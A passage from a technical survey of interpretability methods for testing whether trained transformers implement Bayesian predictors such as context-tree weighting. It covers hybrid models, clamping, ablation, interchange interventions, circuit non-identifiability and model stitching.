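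Another experiment in the study provides better evidence about the ordinary transformer. Akyürek and colleagues calculated how often each symbol appeared in each artificial sequence, how often it followed earlier occurrences of the sequence's last symbol, and how often it followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols together. They trained a small feed-forward network to predict the next symbol from these frequencies alone. Its predictions were closer to those of a 12-layer transformer (an average distance of 0.16) than the transformer's were to the true probabilities (0.36). The two predictors therefore made many of the same errors, which would be surprising if the transformer had identified the automaton.

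The version of the small network that best matched the transformer received proportions instead of counts. Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes, which are small networks that estimate a given quantity from another network's internal vectors. The probes recovered frequencies after one or two symbols more accurately from transformers than from the other architectures, but transformers had no clear advantage for counts. This matters for context trees because their exact blending weights depend on the counts. However, a transformer might store only the functions of the counts that it needs. Predicting these automata, by contrast, depends more on which symbols can follow a given state than on how often each has occurred, because all the possible symbols are equally probable.

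### Holding activations fixed during training

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) used constructed quantities to study how induction heads develop. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, for which the network had to give the matching label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the network could find the answer only in the context.

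Singh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers without feed-forward parts on this task. For a long time the networks guessed between the two labels in the context and were right half the time. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. To find out why the change was so abrupt, the researchers fixed some of the network's activations at chosen values from the start of training, which they call clamping, and let the rest learn. For example, they made a first-layer head always attend to the previous position.

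This first clamp made little difference. Supplying the entire first-layer computation, including the copied information, shortened the transition from about 200,000 training steps to 75,000. When Singh and colleagues supplied everything the network needed to find the matching character, the copying of its label developed smoothly. When they supplied the copying instead, there was still a short plateau and a quick transition. They concluded that the first layer, the matching of queries to keys and the copying of labels have to develop together.

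A toy model shows why parts that each develop smoothly can produce a sudden change together. Suppose the output is the product of three numbers, $abc$, and the target is 1. Under squared error, $a$ changes at a rate proportional to $bc(1-abc)$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If $a$ is still 0.1 but $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the rate is 0.9, about 90 times as high, so each number changes slowly until the other two have grown.

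Singh and colleagues used the three parts to explain how the training data affect when induction heads form. More kinds of characters delayed their formation, and in the clamped networks this change slowed only matching. More labels also delayed it, but in the clamped networks they slowed only copying. In each case, the slower part accounts for a delay that also occurs without clamping.

The experiment suggests that a hybrid model may do better than an ordinary network of the same size because it is easier to train, even if some setting of the ordinary network's weights would perform just as well. The hybrid's constructed layer supplies useful information from the first training step, while the later layers of an ordinary network must at first learn from poor inputs.

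### Curve detectors and transplants

The best-known attempt to rewrite part of a trained network by hand comes from image recognition. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network from 2014, and some of its neurons respond to curves with a particular orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network builds these neurons from detectors for lines and edges. They then followed the same principles to fill in by hand the weights of a blank network with hundreds of neurons in five layers. On artificial images of curves with various radii and orientations, the hand-written neurons responded much like the trained ones.

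*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) treats this agreement as evidence that the description of the circuit is accurate. Similar responses alone wouldn't establish this, since other circuits could also detect curves. But Cammarata and colleagues derived their design from the trained weights before they tested it, which strengthens the case and means the test was mainly a way to check whether they had missed anything essential. Artificial curves are an easier test than photographs, though, because colour and texture in photographs can also affect the neurons.

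Transplanting the hand-written curve neurons into InceptionV1 would test whether the rest of the network can use them. According to Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI*, a collection of open problems in interpretability, researchers did this and "(mostly)" recovered the network's original performance. Nanda says the circuit has about 50,000 parameters but gives no figure for the recovery, and lists how much performance can be recovered as an open problem. Nanda also warns that this account of image models may contain errors. A useful recovery percentage would also require knowing the network's accuracy without any curve neurons. If removing them lowered accuracy by three percentage points and the hand-written ones restored two, the recovery would be two thirds, even though the final accuracy would be only one point below the original.

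*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later used sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into a larger number of more specific features, and found curve detectors missing from the original circuit. These filled gaps between the detectors found among individual neurons, and a hand-written copy of only the known neurons would have lacked them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found a similar circuit in a vision transformer, where contrast features combine into line detectors and these into curve detectors. The general design therefore isn't specific to InceptionV1, although the 2025 paper analysed learned features and didn't rebuild them.

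It is easier in one respect to replace part of a convolutional network. Each neuron in InceptionV1 passes its value through its own nonlinear function, so the neuron is a natural unit to replace. In a transformer, one would first have to match the constructed layer to the arbitrary directions of the network's residual stream. Singh and colleagues mention Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, as a complement to their own tool. Such compilers save the work of writing the weights but don't solve this problem. The replacement would be easier in D'Angelo and Flammarion's transformers, because in one version the output of every head goes into a separate slot. The main obstacle would be the learned codes for the past positions, which could still differ between the constructed and trained layers.

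Redundancy can also make a transplant look more successful than it is. In the network that Singh and colleagues trained on handwritten characters, the second layer had eight heads. Switching off any one head other than the strongest barely changed accuracy. Replacing one of these seven with a constructed head would therefore probably leave accuracy unchanged, even if the constructed head did nothing useful. The strongest head alone achieved about 98% accuracy, and so did the other seven together. A fairer test would be to switch off those seven, replace the strongest head with a constructed one, and compare the resulting accuracy with the original head's 98%.

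## Tests that separate algorithms with the same loss: changed data and internal interventions

One can also test a trained network without inserting constructed parts. Two algorithms with near-optimal loss may still disagree on rare sequences or on sequences from other sources, and they may compute different intermediate quantities. Telling them apart requires either an input on which they disagree or access to the network's intermediate values.

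### Inputs on which algorithms disagree

CTW's use of sibling contexts makes it possible to design such inputs. Take the alphabet {a, b, c} with $D=2$ and $\alpha=\lambda=0.5$, and compare these two sequences, treating the first two symbols of each as given:

- c a a b a c a a b a c a
- c a a b a b a c a a c a

Both sequences end in c, a. In both, ca has been followed by a twice, a has been followed by each symbol twice, and the overall counts are six a's, two b's and two c's. A network that only collects exact statistics for the current suffixes would therefore make the same prediction for both.

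The siblings differ, however. In the first sequence, b always follows aa and c always follows ba. In the second, b and c have each followed both contexts once. The first pattern is better evidence that the symbol before a matters, and CTW takes this into account through the odds of length 2 against length 1:

$$\frac{\omega_2}{\omega_1}=\frac{P_e(\text{ca})\,P_e(\text{aa})\,P_e(\text{ba})}{P_e(\text{a})}$$

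These odds are 40 to 1 for the first sequence and 4.4 to 1 for the second. From the first to the second, the blending weight on length 2 drops from 0.94 to 0.62, and the predicted probability of a drops from 0.70 to 0.63. A network that shifted its predictions by the right amount on many such pairs must be using some information about the siblings. Average loss would hardly reveal this, because few random sequences isolate the effect so cleanly.

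### Retraining on sources outside CTW's prior

In the 2024 version of their study, Zhou and colleagues also tested transformers on data for which CTW is no longer optimal. They drew the maximum order of each tree uniformly from 1 to 3 and, in each context, gave one randomly chosen symbol a probability of zero. They trained transformers on these sources and compared them with CTW on new ones, leaving CTW at its usual $\alpha=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.15$. Even two-layer transformers predicted better than CTW, and adding layers usually improved predictions slightly more.

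CTW did worse because it had the wrong prior. Once $b$ and $c$ have both followed a context, a predictor with the right prior can rule out $a$. CTW's estimate for that context still assigns $a$ a probability of 0.14 after two observations and 0.04 after ten. If the context occurs 28 times, the average in the main experiments with $D=3$, this wasted probability adds roughly 0.04 nats per symbol to CTW's loss. The two-layer network's gap to the optimum in those experiments was 0.013 nats, so a network that learned the new prior about equally well would easily beat CTW.

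A fairer reference would be the Bayesian predictor for the new prior, which is not hard to compute. The distributions in different contexts are still independent, so the CTW recursion still works if $P_e$ is changed to average over the three possible forbidden symbols. One would run the recursion with maximum depths of 1, 2 and 3 and average the three root values. No transformer could beat this predictor on average, and the gap between it and the networks would measure how well they had learned the prior.

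The experiment is evidence against the idea that transformers can only learn a fixed copy of CTW with its default settings. Training evidently adapts the estimates, the blending or both to the sources. But these networks were trained on different data from the networks in the main experiments, so their success tells us little about how the earlier networks work. A more informative test would give sequences with forbidden symbols to a network trained on CTW's own prior, without retraining it. If that network computes CTW, it should assign each forbidden symbol the same probability as CTW does.

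*The LZ78 Source* (2025) contains another comparison in which CTW isn't the Bayesian predictor. Its sequences come from a tree that the LZ78 compression algorithm extends as it reads, so the contexts can keep getting longer. Transformers with three to five layers, trained on this source, performed about as well as CTW with depths of three to five. CTW isn't optimal here, so the transformers must fall short of the optimum by about the same amount. A shared limitation, such as using only the last few symbols, could explain this even if the algorithms differ.

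### Sources with shared structure

Feder and Urbanke kept the weights of their trained transformers fixed, changed the test conditions, and compared the transformers' responses with those of the Bayesian predictor for the training sources. Most of their sources are first-order Markov chains in which observations in one context give information about other contexts.

In the product source, each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of numbers from 1 to 8, and the two numbers follow independent Markov chains. A predictor that uses this structure has to learn two 8 × 8 tables with 112 free probabilities in total, while an unrestricted table for 64 symbols has 4,032. The encoding, which assigns symbols to pairs, is the same in all training sequences, so a network can store it in its weights. In a harder version, there are 16 symbols, one number in each pair has 2 possible values and the other has 8,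 and every sequence has a new, hidden encoding.

The shared-base source also has 64 symbols. All contexts in a sequence start from the same base distribution, in which some symbols are much more common than others. Each context multiplies these probabilities by its own random factors and rescales them to sum to one. A depth $L$ between 0 and 8 controls how uneven these factors are. At $L=0$ all contexts have the same distribution, so the order of the symbols carries no information. A control version has a uniform base, so one context provides almost no information about another.

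Feder and Urbanke measure regret, the expected extra loss per symbol compared with a predictor that already knows the source's parameters. With the hidden encoding, two-layer transformers from two training runs had regrets of 0.143 and 0.134 bits after 1,024 symbols, slightly worse than the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040 bits, close to the optimum of 0.038.

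With the hidden encoding, a good approximation can be very different from the exact calculation. The exact Bayesian predictor sums over 259,459,200 essentially different encodings, too many for a network of this size to go through one by one. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the network instead works out the pairs from similarities between the symbols' statistics, but they did not test this inside the network. The remaining errors occur at positions that fit this suggestion. The eight-layer networks' gap was 0.022 to 0.025 bits after 256 symbols, when the evidence has ruled out some encodings but many are still plausible, and only about 0.002 bits after 1,024.

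### Four tests with fixed weights

The table gives one result from each of the four main tests:

| Test | Quantity, in bits per symbol | Bayesian predictor | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled symbols | Regret after 1,024 symbols | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Two new transition tables | Regret after 1,024 symbols | 0.417 | 0.416 |
| A symbol's first appearance | Saving over uniform guessing after 64 symbols | 0.799 | 0.793 |
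| Value of copying | Gain from using the order after 64 symbols | 0.262 | 0.263 |

For the source mismatch test, Feder and Urbanke trained networks on the product source with its fixed encoding and then randomly permuted the 64 labels. The next value of one number in the pair could now depend on both current numbers, but a predictor that treats the two as separate chains can't use this dependence. Its regret therefore approaches a limit above zero as the sequence grows. The limit is the sum of the entropies of each next number given only its own current value, minus the entropy of the next pair given the current pair.

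For the more predictable of the two kinds of source tested, the limit is 2.237 bits. The best possible loss there is 3.11 bits per symbol, so a predictor restricted to separate chains has a long-run loss of about 5.34 bits, not much better than the 6 bits of uniform guessing. After 1,024 symbols, the two-layer transformer's loss almost exactly matched that of the restricted predictor. After only 32 symbols, its regret was 0.209 bits above the Bayesian predictor's, compared with 0.062 bits for four-layer networks.

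A shared mistake of this size is good evidence that the networks rely on the pairs. It doesn't show that they keep a posterior, since any method that estimated two separate tables from the counts would have the same limit.

In the test with a changing source, one or both of the transition tables switched to new random values after 256 symbols. The Bayesian predictor assumes a constant source, so it keeps averaging old observations with new ones. Because the two chains are independent, two new tables must add exactly twice as much regret as one. After 1,024 symbols, one new table had increased the transformer's regret by 0.173 bits and two by 0.350. Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that treats the two numbers separately and in the same way would show this doubling. The size of the regret is more specific evidence, because a network that gave more weight to recent symbols would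 recover faster than the Bayesian predictor. The transformer's regret stayed close to the Bayesian value throughout.

The unseen-context test uses positions where the current symbol has just appeared for the first time, so the sequence contains no example of what follows it. In the shared-base source, the other contexts still help because they reveal the common base. Eight-layer networks came within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian predictor in every condition. A simpler rule, predicting from overall symbol frequencies, works almost as well at small depths, but at $L=8$ after 64 symbols its loss was 0.211 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's, compared with 0.012 bits for one of the networks. Networks trained on the uniform-base source correctly made almost uniform predictions on it, while predicting from symbol frequencies increased the loss by up to 0.41 bits.

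For the copying test, Feder and Urbanke trained pairs of four-layer networks from the same starting weights. One network in each pair received ordinary shared-base sequences. The other received the same sequences with all but the first symbol shuffled, so it could learn symbol frequencies but not that a symbol tends to be followed by the one that followed it before. The difference between their losses on ordered sequences measures how much using the order helps prediction. At $L=2$ and $L=3$, using the order reduced the loss by close to the amount the Bayesian calculation gives. At $L=0$, where the order is useless, searching for patterns increased the networks' loss by about 0.06 to 0.07 bits after 32 symbols, compared with 0.03 for the Bayesian predictor.

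The last two tests separate algorithms less sharply than the others because their sequences come from the training family and the relevant cases are common. For example, about a quarter of the shared-base sequences had a new current symbol at position 64. A network with a very small average gap could hardly do badly in a quarter of cases, so a good result on these tests mostly confirms what the loss already implied.

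### A coin that changes its bias

Feder and Urbanke's simplest source produced the clearest disagreement between a transformer and the Bayesian predictor. They took the network trained on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and tested it on a coin whose bias changed from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses.

Under the training prior, each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four and each 0 divides them by four. After 128 tosses at 0.2, the odds against 0.8 are typically about $10^{46}$ to one. When the bias changes to 0.8, the Bayesian predictor continues to favour 0.2 until the number of ones catches up with the number of zeros, which takes about another 128 tosses. During part of this period, the transformer had lower regret than the Bayesian predictor. The difference was largest, at 0.174 bits, after 228 tosses in total.

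This is understandable because the Bayesian prediction is practically 0.2 whether the odds are $10^6$ or $10^{46}$ to one, so the training loss barely penalizes a network for failing to distinguish the two. A network that stopped tracking the evidence precisely once its prediction had settled would look optimal on every ordinary sequence but recover too early when the coin changed. The network trained on a uniform prior, for which the counts affect the prediction at every stage, stayed within 0.009 bits of its Bayesian predictor on the same changing coins.

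Transformers trained on context trees could have a similar weakness. Once a sequence provides overwhelming evidence for one suffix length, CTW still keeps the exact balance between suffix lengths, but a trained network doesn't need to. A source whose tree changes halfway through the sequence could test this.

### Gradient descent and faster methods

Linear regression provides a well-studied pair of rival algorithms. The weight construction by von Oswald and colleagues showed how attention can take a step of gradient descent, but other methods reach the same answer in fewer steps. Let $S$ be the matrix $XX^T$ of the inputs. If gradient descent starts at zero with learning rate $\eta$, the fraction of the error left after $t$ steps is $(1-\eta s)^t$ in a direction where $S$ has eigenvalue $s$. Iterative Newton's method instead improves an approximate inverse $M$ of $S$ with the update

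$$M\leftarrow 2M-MSM$$

Each Newton update squares the fraction of the error that remains. If $M$ starts as $\eta$ times the identity matrix, $k$ updates give exactly the same solution as $2^k$ steps of gradient descent. We therefore can't tell nine Newton updates from 512 gradient steps by the final prediction, but we may be able to by the number of layers. With $\eta=1$ and $s=0.01$, twelve gradient steps leave 89% of the error in that direction. Reducing it below 1% takes 459 gradient steps but only nine Newton updates.

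Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this difference in *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning*. They compared the predictions after each layer of a trained transformer with those after each iteration of both methods. Each middle layer advanced the solution by about three Newton iterations, so the total number of gradient steps needed to match it grew about eightfold per layer. The transformers also did well on data with very unequal eigenvalues, where gradient descent is slow. The layer-by-layer comparison is better evidence than a low final loss because it shows how the solution develops. But it doesn't single out Newton's method, since other fast methods can converge at a similar rate, and a readout fitted to an intermediate layer may itself improve the prediction.

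The two findings are partly compatible. GD++, the variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues needed for their deeper networks, also converges faster than plain gradient descent. Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues later proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) that each layer of a transformer without softmax can be described as a step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the directions in which it moves. The remaining disagreement is mostly about networks with softmax attention and feed-forward parts, which this proof doesn't cover.

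It is much less clear that any of this describes language models. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi compared in-context learning in language models with actual gradient descent on the same examples. The two methods differed in their sensitivity to the order of the examples and in how they changed the models' output probabilities. A gradient step on all examples at once doesn't depend on their order, so order effects count against the simplest version of the hypothesis. They don't rule out gradient descent on some smaller model represented inside the network, but testing that version would first require identifying the smaller model's parameters.

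### More than one algorithm in the same network

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found a case in which a network uses two algorithms. Tests that compare two algorithms often assume that the network uses only one of them.

Their training sequences combined segments of several time series. Each series consisted of vectors of five numbers, and each vector was the previous one multiplied by a fixed random matrix. A label marked the start of every segment, and a series could stop and later resume under the same label. To continue a resumed series, a network could use the label to look up the right series, or it could ignore the label, wait for the segment's first vector, and infer from it which earlier series had resumed.

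Only the label helps to predict the first vector after an interruption, but from the second vector onwards a network could use either the label or the vectors it has just seen. To find out which it uses, researchers can attach the label of one series to the continuation of another, so that the two conflict. Daniels and colleagues tested their 12-layer transformer on sequences unlike its training data and concluded that it used labels for the first vector but relied mainly on the observed vectors after that. It also learned to continue a resumed series earlier in training than it learned to restart one.

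They then used edge pruning, which removes connections inside the network to find a smaller set that is enough for a given prediction. The connections needed for the first vector were separate from those needed for the second. In the context-tree experiments, a network could likewise use one method early in the window, when every count is small, and another later, once the long suffixes have enough data. An average over the window would mix the two methods.

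### Ablation

Ablation tests whether a trained network needs one of its parts. It replaces the output of a head or layer with zero, or with that output's average over many inputs, and compares the predictions with those of the intact network. A large change means that later computations depend on the part, but it doesn't show which quantity the part supplied. Replacing an output with zero can also worsen the predictions just because the later layers have never received such an input.

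*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* used ablation on small transformers, in tasks where the correct predictions are known exactly. In one task, each sequence reveals a random one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, one pair at a time. After $k-1$ pairs, the Bayesian predictor gives equal probability to the $20-k+1$ outputs that have not yet appeared, so its entropy is $\log_2(20-k+1)$ bits. The entropy of a six-layer transformer's predictions differed from this value by an average of 0.003 bits. Removing any one layer increased this error more than tenfold. Among the individual heads, one in the first layer was by far the most important.

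The study calls this the "hypothesis-frame head" because its keys supposedly give each possible input its own nearly perpendicular direction. The evidence for this interpretation is weak. The average absolute cosine between keys was 0.052, compared with 0.082 for the study's random vectors in 192 dimensions. But random vectors spread evenly over all directions in 192 dimensions would average about 0.058, so the keys are hardly closer to perpendicular than random vectors would be. The ablation still shows that the head matters, regardless of how its keys are arranged.

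The same study trained nine-layer transformers on hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes at random and produces the visible symbols. The Bayesian predictor updates the probabilities of five possible states after each symbol. The network received each Markov model's parameters at the start of the sequence, so it had to apply them but not learn them. After training on sequences of 20 observations, its average entropy error was 0.000075 bits at that length, 0.0125 bits at length 30 and 0.0288 bits at length 50.

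The error at length 50 is nearly 400 times as large as at 20, but still small. It grows gradually, with no jump where the training lengths end, which suggests that the network learned an update it can keep applying. The exact accuracy is harder to trust. In a comparison of architectures, the study reports an error of 0.049 bits for another transformer with about the same number of parameters. It also reports an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018 for the hidden Markov task. By Pinsker's inequality, that divergence would limit the average distance to at most 0.0074, so the two figures can't both be right if they describe the same predictions.

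A more telling comparison involves a second network, which the researchers trained without attention in its top two layers:

| Network | Error at 20 | Error at 30 | Error at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformer | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.0288 |
| No attention in the top two layers | 0.00157 | 0.555 | 1.79 |

At the training length, both networks are within 0.002 bits of the correct entropy. At length 50, the restricted network's error is most of the 2.32-bit difference in entropy between complete certainty and a uniform guess over five symbols. This is strong evidence that the two networks compute different functions, which a test at length 20 would barely have shown. But the networks use learned position embeddings, and training on short sequences doesn't adjust the embeddings for later positions. Part of the difference may come from how each network responds to these untrained embeddings.

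Another test in the same study is weaker evidence for genuine Bayesian filtering than the study suggests. Renumbering the hidden states left the transformer's accuracy almost unchanged, but any network with a low average error would pass this test. The training prior is symmetric across states, so a renumbered model is just another typical training example.

### Comparing internal states

If a network implements the Bayesian predictor, its internal states should correspond to those of the Bayesian algorithm. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Meta-Trained Agents Implement Bayes-Optimal Agents*, using recurrent networks trained on prediction and bandit problems. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. They first compared the two systems' behaviour, then looked for a map from one system's states to the other's that also gave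 the right outputs. They found maps that let one system approximately simulate the other.

For a coin with an unknown bias, the Bayesian state is the number of ones and the number of zeros so far. If a network has a corresponding state, a map can recover both counts from it, and the recovered counts can be used to predict the next toss. This is a stricter test than equal loss because the map has to work after every toss. But almost any accurate predictor needs the counts or something equivalent, so we should expect such a map to exist. A flexible map can also recover information that the network stores but never uses.

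### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses the information it stores. Researchers first hypothesize that the network stores a certain quantity in a particular place. They run the network on one sequence and save the contents of that place, then insert them during a run on a different sequence and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. They can make the same exchange in the proposed algorithm to calculate exactly what the network should output if the hypothesis is right.

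In the sequence a b a c a b a, three a's come before the final one. A longer sequence has thirty earlier a's, followed by b and c in the same proportions. Under the add-$\alpha$ rule with $\alpha=1/2$, changing only the count from 3 to 30 in the shorter sequence's calculation lowers the probability of another a from 0.11 to 0.016 and raises that of b from 0.56 to 0.65. If making the same swap between a network's activations on the two sequences has this effect, the network stores a count there and later layers use it as the rule requires. A probe could at most show that the count is present, not that later layers use it.

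The two sequences at the beginning of this section have the same length and the same counts for every current suffix, so they allow a similar test for sibling contexts. If a network computes exact CTW, replacing its stored values for aa and ba in the second sequence with those from the first should raise the probability of a from 0.63 to 0.70. As a control, exchanging the counts for ca or a should change nothing.

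Where the exchange is made matters. Exchanging the whole vector at the last position after the final layer would also produce 0.70 in any network that gets both predictions right, because it copies the finished answer. Exchanging the blending weights would have the same effect. In the layer-by-layer construction, corrected to include the latest observations, the heads of layer 3 carry the sibling values to the last position, so one would exchange the outputs of those heads before the feed-forward part uses them.

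In an ordinary trained network, we don't know which directions of the residual stream hold these values, or whether the network stores them separately. One can search for directions that produce the predicted changes, but a flexible enough search may find some that work only on the sequences used to find them. The directions would also have to work on new pairs with other suffixes and counts. If none did, the network might still use the sibling information in another form, such as a single number for how strongly the symbol before a affects what comes next. One could then exchange that number in the same way.

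## Theory: when input-output agreement cannot identify a mechanism

Hand-built layers, attention maps and interventions provide evidence for different claims about transformers. For context trees there are four, and each needs an extra premise to lead to the next:

| Claim | Main evidence | Premise needed to reach the next claim |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: some transformer can compute the CTW prediction | The construction with $D+2$ layers | What the chosen statistics leave out hardly affects the loss |
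| Sufficiency: certain suffix statistics are enough for low loss | Hybrid models | A network with low loss must contain these statistics |
| Representation: the trained transformer contains them | Attention maps and probes | Later layers combine them in the stated steps |
| Use: the trained transformer predicts from them in those steps | Interventions on internal values | – |

The construction alone doesn't show that the statistics in the hybrids are sufficient, because its upper layers also fetch values for sibling contexts. Zhou and colleagues therefore had to test this experimentally. When constructed layers supplied frequencies and counts for the current suffixes, TF 2-0 predicted about as well as an ordinary two-layer transformer, and it did worse without the counts.

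The weakest inference is from the statistics being sufficient to the network representing them. Other statistics might work just as well, and none of the hybrids was given an equally informative alternative set. For instance, a head that also attends to a beginning-of-sequence token can produce smoothed frequencies without the network storing a count. Even if a probe finds the counts, the network may not use them.

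### One set of counts, several rules

A small example shows how much sufficiency leaves undetermined. The alphabet is {a, b}, with $D=1$ and $\alpha=\lambda=0.5$, and a flexible trained layer receives the overall counts and the counts of what followed earlier occurrences of the last symbol. The layer can subtract the second set of counts from the first to get the counts for the other context, so it has all the information exact CTW needs.

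It could also learn a simpler blending rule. If $s$ is the last symbol and $p_0(q)$ the smoothed overall frequency of $q$, the rule predicts

$$\frac{n_s(q)+c\,p_0(q)}{N_s+c}$$

This is the Bayesian prediction if $p_0$ is known and the distribution for each context is drawn from a Dirichlet prior centred on $p_0$. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* uses a related prior, which centres the distribution for each context on that of the next shorter suffix. The rule gives the longer suffix a weight of $N_s/(N_s+c)$, which grows with more data whether or not the previous symbol matters.

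The table compares the two rules' probabilities for b, with $c=1.5$. Every sequence starts with an a that the counts leave out:

| Symbols after the initial a | CTW | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| b a | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| b a b a | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| b a b a b a | 0.857 | 0.833 |
| b a b a b a b a | 0.894 | 0.864 |
| a a b b b a b a b a b a | 0.566 | 0.633 |

On the alternating sequences, using the simpler rule instead of CTW adds less than 0.005 nats to the expected loss per prediction, about as much as the average gap of the four-layer transformers. The last sequence separates the rules better. In that sequence, b followed a in four of six cases, which could easily be chance, so CTW keeps more than half its weight on the overall frequencies.

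A lookup table is harder to rule out. After six symbols, the counts for the two contexts can take at most 84 combinations of values, and a table could store CTW's answer for each. Its predictions would match CTW's on every sequence of that length. Only testing longer sequences or inspecting the layer could distinguish the two.

If a model with such a layer predicts well, we learn that the counts are enough, but not which rule the layer applies. We can use loss to exclude some rules, such as Kneser–Ney smoothing and prediction by partial matching.

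In the actual hybrids, with three symbols and trees up to five levels deep, the trained part can't be running exact CTW, because the constructed layers supply counts only for the current suffixes, and subtraction no longer recovers each sibling separately. The trained part must have learned some other rule that comes close. It can't be a complete lookup table either, since the overall counts alone can take about 1.2 million combinations at the end of the window. But a feed-forward network can store rough answers for typical counts and interpolate between them, and the line between doing this and approximating CTW's formula isn't obvious.

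### Many explanations of one small network

Looking inside the network doesn't always identify the mechanism either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could check a very large number of possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "x or y, but not both" or as "x and not y, or y and not x", which give the same outputs but different intermediate values.

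In one search, they listed every circuit (a subset of the network's neurons and connections) and kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for every consistent way to label the neurons in these circuits as logic gates. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 consistent labelings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

A neuron can have several labels because its activation is a real number that the researcher has to interpret as "0" or "1". Suppose the activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one input is 1, and 1 when both are 1. With a threshold of 0.25 the neuron is an OR gate, and with a threshold of 0.75 it is an AND gate.

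The other search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could represent their intermediate variables. Méloux and colleagues tested these groups with interchange interventions and found 159 mappings that passed every test, including some for each algorithm. Even perfect intervention results therefore didn't identify a single algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of labelled circuits grew from 38 to 910,000, and that of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates.

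Some of these alternatives are trivial. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out, changing coordinates or adding a variable that doesn't affect the output makes a circuit formally different. Alternatives are also unusually easy to find for XOR, because it has only four input combinations, apart from noise. A context-tree predictor has to give good probabilities after an enormous variety of histories, which should rule out many more explanations. But it is also a much larger network, and nobody has counted the explanations that would remain.

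The problem extends beyond toy networks to pretrained language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested subsets of neurons in these models and found that alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence. But alternatives that pass one test may fail another. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits obtained with different reasonable analysis methods and found that they were not functionally interchangeable.

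### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Interchange interventions on a large network also require a map from its activations to the variables of the proposed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be any invertible function, it can align a network with essentially any algorithm for the same task.

The theorem assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable and that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. It also assumes that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output, that the network has enough structure to match the order of the algorithm's steps, and that the network solves the task. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently complicated map can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. It can recover the input from the activations,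 calculate the algorithm's variable from it, and choose new activations that produce the output the algorithm requires after a swap.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't solve the task. In one task, the network received two pairs of vectors and had to answer "true" if the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. With a flexible map, a network with random weights gave the output that the algorithm predicted after more than 80% of the swaps. In another task, the model had to name the recipient in a sentence where one of two people gives something to the other. With flexible maps, randomly initialised language models of 31 to 410 million parameters gave the predicted output after every swap.

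Linear maps gave more informative results. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, and the accuracy of the linear maps roughly followed its progress. But linear maps sometimes did better than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task. The flexible maps failed on test sentences with names that were absent from the maps' training data, which suggests that they had partly memorised the examples.

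The same thing could happen in a search for CTW's sibling values. A flexible map might calculate $\ln P_w(\text{aa})$ from traces of the sequence in the activations, even if the network never calculates it. The map's success would then show only that the activations contain enough information to calculate the value, as the raw sequence does.

### Connectors between networks

A trained connector can mislead in a similar way. In model stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver, and train only a small layer between the two. Stitching is like a transplant that uses a learned map between the two networks' coordinates.

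*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) joined image classifiers trained from different random weights, with little loss of accuracy. It used simple connectors, meant to align the representations without improving them, and treated success as evidence that the networks had similar representations. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, then connected a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another and still got high accuracy. They suspected that the connectors were producing other representations that happened to work, rather than reproducing the receiving layer's usual input.

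Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, using networks whose information they could control. They trained a sender to classify ten plain background colours and a receiver to classify greyscale handwritten digits, then trained a connector to map each colour to one of the digit classes. The joined network classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer they tested, although none of its input images contained a digit.

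Stitching can work even without a sender network. Smith and colleagues replaced the sender's output with clusters of random vectors, one per class, and connected them to a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. From the fourth block of layers onwards, the receiver classified the vectors with 100% accuracy, compared with its usual 76% on photographs. At the first two blocks, accuracy was below 5%. Smith and colleagues think that stitching works largely because the classes form separate clusters, so the connector only has to send each cluster to a region that the receiver associates with the right class. In a related test on digit networks, accuracy fell when they added enough noise to blur the clusters.

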